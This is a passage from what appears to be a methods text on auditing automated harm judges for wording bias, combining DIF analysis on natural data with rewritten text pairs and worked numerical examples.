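Rewriting estimates how wording affects a judge's decisions on texts that the auditor has chosen and edited. DIF methods can show where a judge treats apparently equally harmful texts differently in natural data, such as in particular topics or forums. An auditor can therefore run a DIF analysis first, then rewrite texts mainly from the categories with the largest gaps, plus a few other categories for comparison.

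The natural data also show how much each effect matters in practice. Suppose rewriting shows that swearing raises the flag rate by 20 points for complaints about companies and by 2 points for questions to a chatbot. If a platform's toxically worded texts are 10% complaints and 90% questions, the average effect is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 points. In an audit with equal numbers of each, the average would be 11 points.

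If the DIF is large but rewriting has little effect, the matching may be poor, or the judge may be reacting to something else that toxic texts have in common. If rewriting has a large effect but the DIF is small, the human ratings used for matching may share the judge's bias.

Rewritten pairs can also provide the anchor that a panel of judges lacks. In the earlier three-judge example, judge B's bias and the extra harm of toxic texts added up to 1.7. If we estimate from rewritten pairs that judge B's bias is 1.0, the toxic texts must be more harmful by 0.7 on average. This assumes that toxic wording affects the judge as strongly in natural texts as in rewritten ones, so the pairs should come from the same collection as the texts in the panel analysis.
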